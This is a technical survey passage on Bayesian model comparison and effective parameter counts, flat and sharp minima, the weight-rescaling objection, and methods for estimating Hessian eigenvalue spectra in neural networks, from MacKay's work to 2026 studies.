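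The derivation has two advantages over the evidence: it doesn't require Gaussian noise or a correct prior. But it assumes that the test inputs are at exactly the same positions as the training inputs. MacKay reported that the GPE did not always predict generalisation well and attributed this to that assumption, which breaks down for very flexible models. His own curve-fitting problem, with 60 bumps and 37 points, shows why. As alpha approaches zero, the curve passes through every point, the training error goes to zero and the count goes to 37. The formula then predicts a test error of 2σ², which is correct for new measurements at the same 37 positions but doesn't account for how wildly the curve may swing between them.

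The GPE and the evidence also penalise a determined direction by different amounts. To compare them, multiply the GPE by n/(2σ²), which turns it into the data misfit plus gamma. If alpha satisfies the evidence condition and the large eigenvalues grow in proportion to n × alpha/gamma, MacKay shows that minus the log evidence scales as

data misfit + ½ gamma × (log(n/gamma) + 1)

For gamma = 50 and n = 400, the GPE penalty is 50 and the evidence penalty is 77. With 40,000 examples and the same gamma, the GPE penalty would still be 50, but the evidence penalty would be 192. The evidence therefore penalizes extra directions more heavily than the GPE does, and the difference grows with the amount of data.

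A third group had arrived at nearly the same expression by experiment. Isabelle Guyon, Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues were estimating the test error of handwriting classifiers with a formula based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of examples a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. They used an "effective" version of this dimension, which MacKay identified with gamma. The formula's penalty had two constants, which they fitted to data. It matches the evidence penalty if the constants are ½ and 1, and Guyon told MacKay that the fitted values were close to these.

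### Twenty-eight decay constants

In 1993 Thodberg, at the Danish Meat Research Institute, tested MacKay's framework on real spectroscopy data and found that networks with high evidence generalised well there too.

MacKay entered a competition run by the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers between December 1992 and April 1993. In one part, entrants received 2,926 hourly readings of a building's use of electricity, cooling water and heating water, along with the weather, and had to make predictions for the following 54 days. It wasn't obvious which inputs would help. The average humidity over the last 72 hours might help predict the target, or it might correlate with it only by chance, in which case a network would fit the coincidence.

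In *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, MacKay gave each input its own decay constant, a method he called automatic relevance determination. If an input is useless, its weights don't help the fit, so a large constant raises the evidence and shrinks the weights towards zero. Each network had 4 to 8 hidden units and 28 decay constants, and the loop fitted all 28 at once. Testing every combination of even three values per constant on held-out data would have taken 3²⁸ training runs, or about 23 trillion.

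The entry won by a wide margin. Its error for heating water was about half that of the median entrant. It is less clear how much the 28 constants contributed. When MacKay trained the finished networks further with only three constants, the error on held-out data rose by between 5% and 30%. On the competition's test data, the same change raised the error by 10% for electricity and 4% for cooling water but lowered it by 7% for heating water. He thought the method may have helped most by guiding the choice of inputs, because it led him to include weather averages over long periods.

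Computing the evidence for these networks "proved problematic", so he ranked them by their error on held-out data and averaged the predictions of the best ones. The evidence was supposed to make such a validation set unnecessary. The gammas were still useful here for setting the decay constants. He had also left out by hand the stretches of data that his first models fitted badly, because his noise model made no allowance for outliers, some of which came from water pipes that had burst in a frost.

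### When most weights are undetermined

One objection to fitting 28 constants by maximising the evidence is that a proper Bayesian would average over them. In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay concedes that the rival procedure, which integrates over alpha first, has advantages. It makes no approximation until it has found the most probable weights, and the integral can be reused for other data sets. Finding those weights also doesn't require the Hessian. MacKay had himself suggested a version of the procedure for networks, as a "quick and dirty" substitute for the full loop.

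The two procedures differ in whether k or gamma is the numerator of the fraction that sets alpha. For a given |w|², using k makes the effective alpha about 11% too large in a network with 50 weights and a gamma of 45, and a thousand times too large in one with a million weights and a gamma of 1,000. The stronger decay then shrinks the weights, which raises alpha again in the next round, as happened with the unmeasured widgets.

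MacKay compares this with pruning, which deletes weights that a network doesn't need. Deleting weights that decay has already pushed to zero should not change the best decay constant, alpha, for the rest, but when the formula uses k, deleting them lowers it. Integrating over the noise level first causes a bias in the opposite direction. The two biases cancel when gamma/k equals n/(n + k), which may be why the cruder method sometimes works.

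He also worked out how much error the evidence method introduces by fixing alpha at its best value. For a linear model whose alpha has a single sharp peak, the mean and standard deviation of nearly any prediction are off by about 1/√gamma times the standard deviation. The exception is the direction from zero to the fitted weights. Raising alpha pulls the fitted weights towards zero, the poorly determined ones by the largest fraction, so part of their movement lies along this direction. Fixing alpha leaves out that movement and makes the error bar too small, so MacKay gave a correction. The accuracy depends on gamma and not on k, so adding undetermined weights does not reduce it. He expected the argument to carry over to networks but proved it only for linear models. He also warned against maximising over many constants at once, and for the competition he relied on the relevance of each input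 being roughly independent of the others.

### Neal samples the posterior

Radford Neal, at the University of Toronto, dropped the Gaussian approximation. His method, hybrid Monte Carlo, treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling on a surface whose height is −log posterior. The computer gives the ball a random push, simulates its path, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. After many pushes, the accepted positions are a sample from the posterior, and the prediction is the network's output averaged over that sample. Neal's programs also sample the decay constants, so there is no need to choose between optimising them and integrating them out first.

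Sampling doesn't require a Hessian or a quadratic approximation. The posterior's billions of symmetric copies don't matter either, because they all make the same predictions. However, sampling takes a great deal of computation, and samples alone don't give the evidence. MacKay recommended sampling for predictions but called evaluating the evidence this way a difficult undertaking. The method also doesn't produce a count like gamma.

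Neal also disagreed with matching the size of a network to the amount of data. The prior is supposed to describe what one believes about the true function before seeing any data. The motion of a robot arm, for example, does not get simpler when there are fewer measurements of it, so a small data set is no reason to use a small network. Neal recommended using as many hidden units as the computer can handle and relying on the prior to control overfitting.

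This works only if the prior makes sense for large networks. If every output weight keeps the same prior variance while the number of hidden units, H, grows, the outputs grow without limit. Neal made the variance of the output weights proportional to 1/H. The prior over functions then converges as H increases, and for Gaussian weights the limit is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Beyond some size, adding hidden units hardly changes which functions are plausible under the prior. Neal's 1994 thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, reports good results on small data sets from large networks with such priors. It became a book in 1996.

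Neal's argument seems to conflict with the robot-arm result, where the evidence peaked at 10 to 12 hidden units. If the prior over functions approaches a limit as the network grows, the evidence for the whole architecture should level off. MacKay had seen this happen with his bumps, where adding more beyond a certain density did not lower the evidence. But his robot-arm figures were for single solutions, and a larger network spreads its posterior over more of them. The evidence for single solutions can therefore peak even if the larger architecture is just as probable.

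## Flat minima and the rescaling objection, 1993 onwards

Neal dropped the curvature approximation, but other researchers made curvature a target of training. Each weight direction that the data determine lowers the Occam factor, so they could train networks towards solutions with few such directions, where the loss stays low over a wide region of weight space. The flat-minima hypothesis is that these solutions generalise better than sharp ones, where the loss rises steeply nearby.

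### The cost of describing a weight

Hinton and van Camp treated training as data compression in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). A sender knows the inputs and the right answers, while a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then its errors, which lets the receiver work out the answers. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the shortest total message. A network that memorises its examples makes small errors, but its weights take many bits to send.

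Hinton and van Camp reduced the cost by allowing the weights to be imprecise. Sender and receiver agree on a Gaussian prior for each weight, and training adjusts both the mean and the width of a Gaussian posterior. If the prior has standard deviation s_p, the posterior has s_q and their means are a distance d apart, the weight costs

log(s_p/s_q) + (s_q² − s_p² + d²)/(2 s_p²)

in units of log₂(e), or about 1.44, bits. With s_p = 1 and d = 0, narrowing a weight to a standard deviation of 0.1 costs 2.6 bits, while narrowing it to 0.995 costs practically nothing. A weight that the data hardly constrain is therefore almost free, however many such weights there are.

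They tested this by training a network with 521 weights on 105 examples to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. On 420 test molecules, the network's squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the mean. The ratio was 0.967 without any penalty and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay tuned on part of the training set. But a linear model with weight decay reached 0.291 when they tuned the decay on the test data, so the improvement was small.

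The shortest message Hinton and van Camp found came from a network that did no better than guessing the mean and had all its weights equal except the output bias. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing the weights. To avoid this solution, they first counted the description length of the weights at 5% of its proper value, then gradually raised the percentage.

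### Boxes in weight space

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a more direct method in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and expanded it in 1997. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays about constant. Their algorithm approximates such a region by a box centred on the current weights. The half-width of the box along each axis is how far that weight can move, while the others move too, without raising the error above a tolerable level. Training then minimises the error plus a constant times the sum of −log(half-width), which favours boxes with large volume.

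In one test, networks learned from 200 noisy points to decide whether a point's horizontal coordinate was positive. The noise made an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Ten ordinary networks exceeded this limit by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten networks trained for flatness exceeded it by at most 0.25 points. Training for flatness left only one hidden unit active, which is all the task requires. The ordinary networks were trained without weight decay, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of flatness from that of regularisation in general. Tests on the German stock index included weight decay among the competing methods. Training for flatness scored up to 63% better than the best competitor, but one of these experiments had only 24 training examples.

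Hochreiter and Schmidhuber saw it as an advantage that their method, unlike Hinton and van Camp's, didn't require choosing a good prior over the weights. But without such a prior, the width of a box has no natural unit.

### Large batches and sharp minima

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived interest in flat minima. Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent or a variant, which estimates the slope of the loss at each step from a small random batch of examples. Larger batches let more computers share the work, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way did worse on new examples.

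Keskar and colleagues trained six networks, each from five random starts, with batches of 256 examples and batches of 10% of the training set. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the trained weights for the highest loss and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

| Data and network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
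|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Speech, fully connected | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10 images, shallow convolutional | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10 images, deep convolutional | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100 images, shallow convolutional | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100 images, deep convolutional | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

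The large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate in all six cases. Even at these sharper solutions, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of narrow valleys until they settle in a wide one. This explanation combines the claim that flat minima generalise better with the claim that training tends to find them because they take up more volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the two claims.

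A larger increase in sharpness did not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. On the digits, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while on the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose by a factor of 9 and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. A sharp solution could also be as accurate as a flat one. When Keskar and colleagues trained on shifted, rotated and reflected copies of the images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones, although the large-batch solution still had a sharpness of 469.

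The accuracy gap between large-batch and small-batch training may have come from the number of weight updates rather than batch size itself, since larger batches mean fewer updates per pass through the data. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later experiments in which adapting the number of updates removed the gap completely. This undermines the explanation based on batch noise, but flatness could still matter if the extra updates lead to flatter solutions.

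### The same function at two curvatures

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a more basic objection for networks whose hidden units use the rectifier, relu(a), which equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by c and dividing the weights out of it by c therefore changes the curvature but leaves every prediction the same.

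The smallest example has two weights:

f(x) = w2·relu(w1·x)

Suppose the training inputs are positive, their squares sum to 1, each right answer equals its input, and the noise variance is 1. For positive w1 the data misfit is then ½(w1·w2 − 1)². Any pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly, and the Hessian at such a pair is

| | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| **w1** | w2² | 1 |
| **w2** | 1 | w1² |

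One eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, because the weights can move along the curve w1·w2 = 1 without changing the function. The other is w1² + w2², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). With z = 1, the effective dimensionality N_eff is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 at the first point and 100.01/101.01 ≈ 0.99 at the second. The two networks make the same prediction for every input, so they generalise equally well.

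Dinh and colleagues proved that if a minimum of a rectifier network has a non-zero Hessian, rescaling the weights can make the largest eigenvalue exceed any chosen number without changing the function the network computes. In deeper networks, rescaling can do this to all the non-zero eigenvalues at once, except at most as many as there are weights in the smallest layer. For example, in a network with layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 10 weights and 500 non-zero eigenvalues, rescaling can make at least 490 of them as large as one likes. N_eff with a fixed z could then rise from 20 to nearly 490 or more, even though the predictions stay the same.

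Volume also fails as a measure of flatness. In the two-weight example, the strip of nearly perfect weights around the curve gets narrower as w1 grows, but its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues showed that the corresponding volume is infinite for every minimum of a network with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure.

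The problem is easy to see in networks with rectifiers, but it affects other networks too, because the Hessian depends on the coordinates used for the weights. The Hessian in the Laplace approximation has the same dependence.

### Curvature relative to the prior

MacKay's gamma depends on the curvature relative to the prior precision, so the effect of rescaling the weights depends on whether the prior is rescaled with them. If it is, going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changes the prior standard deviations from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1. Gull's method, which stretches the axes until the prior has equal width in every direction, then multiplies the four Hessian entries 0.01, 1, 1 and 100 by 100, 1, 1 and 0.01. All four become 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 again, and the count returns to 0.67.

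The description-length argument went wrong by using flatness without the prior, which makes the measure depend on the choice of coordinates. Dinh and colleagues point out that the divergence between posterior and prior, which Hinton and van Camp used as their cost, doesn't depend on that choice.

The calculation is correct, but it only helps if one knows which prior goes with a trained network. MacKay's separate decay constants partly solve this. If the input weights are ten times larger, the loop makes their alpha a hundred times smaller, so rescaling a whole layer has little effect on gamma. But one can also rescale a single hidden unit, and a constant shared by the whole layer cannot adjust for that.

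Keeping the prior fixed instead makes (10, 0.1) a much less plausible solution than (1, 1). With alpha = 1, its prior density is about 2 × 10²¹ times lower, because its squared weights sum to 100.01 instead of 2. Among all positive pairs whose product is 1, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares, so weight decay pulls the weights towards equal size. In an example this small, an alpha of 1 would pull both weights to zero, but with alpha = 0.1 they settle at about 0.95 each.

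A fixed prior works less well for networks with batch normalisation, which standardises the input to each hidden unit. Rescaling all the weights into such a unit does not change the predictions, but halving them quadruples the curvature. Weight decay favours smaller weights, so the prior density is higher at the sharper point.

This matters for the large-batch results because Keskar and colleagues' networks used batch normalisation. Their small-batch solutions ended 3 to 10 times further from the starting weights than the large-batch ones. If the small-batch weights were also larger by that factor, their curvature would be 9 to 100 times lower for that reason alone, which is comparable to much of the difference in sharpness. The box they searched to measure sharpness grew with the size of each weight, but hardly at all for weights much smaller than 1.

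Measuring both curvature and weight size reduces the rescaling problem. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines them in a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on test error that depends on how far the posterior is from a prior. It notes that simple rescalings that lower the sharpness often increase the size of the weights, so the combination is more robust than sharpness alone.

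Maddox and colleagues found that N_eff tracked test error. They acknowledge that it changes under rescaling, and they compare only models with the same parameterisation. This restriction excludes arbitrary changes of coordinates but not Dinh and colleagues' construction, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two settings of the same model. They therefore also have to assume that training doesn't leave some networks much more unevenly scaled than others.

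### Adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how the loss responds when each weight moves in proportion to its own size, so it doesn't require choosing a prior. The worst-case version is the largest rise in the loss when every weight w_i can move by up to rho × |w_i|, for some small rho. The average version, for small random movements, is approximately rho²/2 times the sum of w_i² times the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. In the two-weight example, this sum is 1 + 1 = 2 at (1, 1) and 100 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 at (10, 0.1). Rescaling therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and it also has no effect under a prior whose standard deviation for each weight equals the weight's fitted size.

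Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if sharper models always have higher test error, −1 if they always have lower, and near 0 if there is no relationship. Earlier studies had found positive correlations, mostly on small image data sets.

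Across 56 vision transformers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness did not identify the models with the lowest ImageNet error, and the flatter models consistently did worse on altered or unusual images. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds, error on one set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but its correlation with sharpness was at most 0.04.

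Some of these models had not completely fitted their training data, so the slope of the loss, as well as its curvature, could have affected the measurements. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same image alterations, sharper ones tended to have higher test error. But across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. For the transformers, one version gave −0.68. Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate, the size of the training steps, than with test error. Networks trained with higher learning rates had lower sharpness, but whether higher learning rates improve generalisation depends on the task.

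They also studied a model with one copy of the two-weight example, without the rectifier, for each input. The product of each pair of weights is that input's coefficient. With suitable scaling, average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest of them. The sum is a good guide to generalisation when most of the true coefficients are zero, while the largest value is better suited to true coefficients of similar size. The right measure therefore depends on the data, even among measures that rescaling does not affect.

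These experiments did not measure gamma. If the largest eigenvalue rises from 100 to 1,000, a sharpness measure based on that eigenvalue increases tenfold, but with alpha = 1 gamma rises by only 0.009. The results count against the general claim that flatter minima generalise better, but they don't show that gamma fails to predict generalisation.

### Later tests

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, also used measures that layer rescaling doesn't affect. They plotted 240 minima of two convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10. Without regularisation, flatter solutions had smaller gaps between training and test performance. But weight decay, altered images and sharpness-aware minimisation (a training method designed to find flat minima) often led to sharper solutions that generalised better. They suggest that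 a sharp minimum may reflect a function that requires precise weights, such as one with a tight boundary between classes.

A test on language models also went against the hypothesis. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With AdamW, a common optimiser, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap between training and test loss. Rescaling the weights can change this measure, so differences in weight size could partly explain the correlation.

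*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian, and unchanged by layer rescaling, correlates strongly with generalisation. It also notes that some rescaling-invariant measures can track generalisation better than others.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested sixteen pairs of measures, one of sharpness and one of complexity. Well-chosen pairs explained generalisation well in a range of settings, though the result depended heavily on how far they moved the weights when measuring sharpness. Even these pairs sometimes failed, and they could not tell whether better measurements would remove the failures or a third factor was missing.

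## Measuring how many directions are flat, 2016 onwards

Unlike most sharpness measures, gamma depends on the Hessian's whole spectrum, meaning how many eigenvalues there are of each size. The Hessian of a network with 168 million weights has 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would take about 110 petabytes to store. Since 2016, researchers have computed exact spectra for tiny networks and estimated them for large ones without storing the matrix.

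### Curvature without the matrix

A computer can cheaply calculate the product of the Hessian with any chosen vector v. This product, Hv, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights w move along v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

Hv ≈ [gradient at (w + εv) − gradient at (w − εv)] / 2ε

where ε is a small step. Barak Pearlmutter published an exact version in 1994. For the bowl 0.1·x₁² + 2·x₂², the gradient is (0.2x₁, 4x₂), so v = (1, 1) gives Hv = (0.2, 4).

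The Lanczos method turns these products into estimates of the eigenvalues. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H again and again, and each time keeps only the part perpendicular to the vectors it already has. After m steps it has an m × m matrix that describes how H acts on those m directions, and the eigenvalues of this small matrix are easy to find. Each of them, called a Ritz value, stands for a group of eigenvalues of H. The method also gives the share of all k eigenvalues that belongs to each group. Averaging the result over a few random starting vectors is called stochastic Lanczos quadrature. With θ_j for the Ritz values, the count follows directly:

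N_eff(H, z) ≈ k × sum of share_j × θ_j / (θ_j + z)

This example uses the six eigenvalues from earlier, which run from 1000 down to 0.01, and a starting vector with equal components along all six eigenvectors. After one step the only Ritz value is their average, 185, and the estimate of N_eff at z = 1 is 5.97. After two steps the Ritz values are 993, which counts as 1.02 eigenvalues, and 19, which counts as the other 4.98, and the estimate falls to 5.75. After six steps it reaches the exact value, 3.50. The early steps find the largest eigenvalues and lump the rest together. If no eigenvalue is negative, lumping can only raise the estimate, because h/(h + z) is concave in h.

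The number of steps limits what a measurement can show about flat directions. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, give a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. By this rule, 10 steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 100 times smaller than the largest, 90 steps about 8,000 times smaller, and 1,200 steps about 1.4 million times smaller.

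Rounding errors are the other difficulty. The vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, and the method then produces "ghost" copies of eigenvalues it has already found. Correcting this means keeping every vector in memory. Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 processors, to run 1,200 steps on a network of 168 million weights.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual part

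For one training example with a single output f and loss ℓ(f), the chain rule splits the Hessian in two:

Hessian = ℓ″(f) × (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ + ℓ′(f) × ∇²f

Here ∇f is the vector of first derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. Summing the first term over the examples gives the Gauss–Newton matrix, and summing the second gives the residual part. With squared error, ℓ′ is proportional to the prediction error, so the residual part is zero when the network fits every example exactly. It is also zero when the output is linear in the weights, because ∇²f is then zero.

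The matrix (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ has curvature only in the direction of ∇f. A sum of these matrices over n examples therefore has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, so at least k − n of its k eigenvalues are exactly zero, as Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*. With C outputs per example, the limit on non-zero eigenvalues is n × C, or n × (C − 1) if the outputs are class probabilities, because these sum to 1.

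How much this limit explains depends on the network. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so the limit is 450,000. A network with 28 million weights trained on it must have at least 27.5 million directions with no Gauss–Newton curvature. The limit hardly matters for a network with 460,000 weights. A language model predicts one of thousands of tokens at every position, which makes the limit much higher. For the model that Meterez and colleagues studied, even 10 million positions give a limit of about 80 billion, roughly 500 times the number of weights. If most of that model's directions are flat, the cause must be symmetries of the network or the structure of the data.

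In the two-weight network f(x) = w2·relu(w1·x), the residual part makes the loss curve downwards in one direction at (0.5, 0.5), where training has not finished. The Gauss–Newton matrix there has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, and the residual part has eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.75. The full Hessian is the sum of these two matrices and has eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) notes that in rectifier networks the eigenvalues of the residual part always sum to zero.

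### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) published the first exact Hessian spectra in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*. They trained networks with between 18 and 434 weights to separate two clusters of points. Every trained network had two large eigenvalues, and the others formed a "bulk" close to zero. Extra hidden units added eigenvalues only to the bulk. When the clusters overlapped more, the two large eigenvalues grew.

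In 2017 Sagun and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 2 to 50, using networks with 4,000 to 5,500 weights, and reported as many large eigenvalues as classes. But the cutoff for "large" is partly a matter of judgment. For a rectifier network with 20 classes, a cutoff chosen by eye gave 21 large eigenvalues, while the widest gap between consecutive eigenvalues came after the fourth. For a tanh network with 10 classes, it came after the second.

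They also trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 handwritten digits, and the upper end of the spectrum kept its shape. If that holds for every eigenvalue well above z, then N_eff stays about the same while the number of weights grows sevenfold. A count of determined directions should ideally behave this way, but the experiment covers only small networks and the 120 largest eigenvalues.

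In the same study, Sagun and colleagues questioned the idea behind the large-batch experiments, that sharp and flat valleys are separate. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,000 and then continued with batches of 32, which raised its accuracy by about one percentage point. The loss did not rise anywhere on the straight line between the two solutions, so both lay in the same valley.

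Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same bulk and outliers in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights. He measured the two parts of its Hessian separately and found that the outliers came from one of them, the Gauss–Newton matrix. In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019), he traced the outliers to the way the outputs' gradients cluster by class.

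The bulk came mostly from the residual part. Sagun and colleagues had argued that one can ignore this part late in training, but Papyan found that it was never negligible and was sometimes larger than the Gauss–Newton matrix. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, as users of the Laplace approximation do, therefore changes the largest eigenvalues little but greatly changes the small ones, to which a count with a small z is sensitive.

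Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, tracked the Hessian spectrum through training, estimating it with 90 Lanczos steps. The estimate was almost perfect on a network with 15,910 weights, which was small enough to check against an exact calculation. After the first 1% of training, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. For their ResNet-32, which has 460,000 weights, this means that fewer than 50 eigenvalues were not close to zero. Outlying eigenvalues were prominent only in networks without batch normalisation.

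The data can determine more than 50 directions. In these papers, "close to zero" means small compared with the outliers, whereas gamma depends on an eigenvalue's size relative to alpha. Ghorbani and colleagues blurred each eigenvalue into a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so their plots cannot separate 0.003 from zero. Yet with a weight-decay penalty of 0.0005 on the averaged loss, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.003 is 86% determined. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, the eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half the total curvature.

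### The gradient's small subspace

The outliers suggested that training might use very few directions. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lay in the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of the C largest eigenvalues, where C is the number of classes. In networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this fraction started small and soon approached 1. The subspace changed little over the rest of training, while the one spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

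A small gradient step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the gradient's squared length. Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that a step using only the part of the gradient in the top subspace should lower the loss almost as much as the full step, and that learning may therefore happen in about ten slowly changing directions.

Later experiments contradicted this. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that if small networks are trained normally on CIFAR-10 for a while and every later update is projected onto the top subspace, the training loss stops falling. If the top subspace is instead removed from every update, the loss keeps falling as before, even though this discards most of the gradient. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same when several machines train copies of a network and periodically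 average their weights. The loss stalled or diverged when the averaged updates were confined to the top subspace.

Both observations can be true in a bowl with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other. Suppose noise from small batches keeps pushing the weights 0.05 away from the bottom along the steep direction, while they are still 1 away along the shallow one. The gradient's components are then 5 and 1, so 96% of its squared length is in the steep direction. But the shallow direction accounts for 80% of the remaining loss (0.5 against 0.125). Steps along the steep direction only undo the latest push from the noise, so more training there gains nothing.

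Ghorbani and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2019. In networks without batch normalisation, the gradient was almost perpendicular to the line from the current weights to the final ones. So the data determine the top ten or so directions most precisely, but the network still learns a great deal in directions that are flat by comparison.

### Training in a random subspace

Li and colleagues proposed a different count in 2018. They set the weights to w₀ + Pu, where w₀ is the random initial weights and P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and trained only the d numbers in u. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches a chosen standard, such as 90% of its usual performance. In 2021 Aghajanyan and colleagues applied this to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new task. For one task, training 200 numbers was enough to bring RoBERTa,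 a language model with 335 million weights, to 90% of full performance.

In simple cases, intrinsic dimension agrees with the other counts. The thousand-weight model whose predictions depend only on the sum of its weights has one determined direction. Its perfect solutions fill a 999-dimensional plane, and a random line through weight space almost always crosses that plane, so its intrinsic dimension is also 1.

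In general, though, intrinsic dimension depends on where training starts. If a pretrained model already met the standard on the new task, the intrinsic dimension would be zero, but the task's data might still determine thousands of directions around the solution. RoBERTa's intrinsic dimension of 200 measures how far the model had to change and doesn't measure how many directions its original training had fixed. Gamma also has no equivalent of the 90% standard. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, say it is unclear how intrinsic dimension relates to the effective dimension of the whole pretrained model.

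The answer also depends on how one picks the subspace. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes through the data, extracted 15 directions from the path the weights had taken, and then started training again along only those 15. The second run reached about the same accuracy as ordinary training, 84%. But finding the 15 directions required training all the weights first, so the directions themselves depended on the data.

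*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions by how strongly the final weights respond to a change in the initial weights. Training succeeded with about 300 dimensions from one group of directions, but failed with fewer than about 4,000 from another group, which the paper calls the bulk. This bulk is not the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum.

Training in a random subspace usually works less well than training all the weights. Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, improved it considerably by drawing a new random d-dimensional subspace at every step. Over many steps the weights can then move in far more than d directions, so d no longer measures the effective dimension.

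### Language models

Between the outliers and the smallest eigenvalues, the spectrum often falls smoothly. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reported that the spectra of well-trained networks follow a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In 2025 Tang and colleagues extended this to language models with fewer than a billion weights and reported that the power law helped to predict generalisation.

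Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, computed Hessian–vector products for models too large for one machine. Each machine shifts its own part of the weights by ±εv, and the ordinary training software computes the two gradients. For a model with 160 million weights, the spectrum showed clear outliers when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001, but looked like that of a random matrix when ε was 0.00001 or 0.01.

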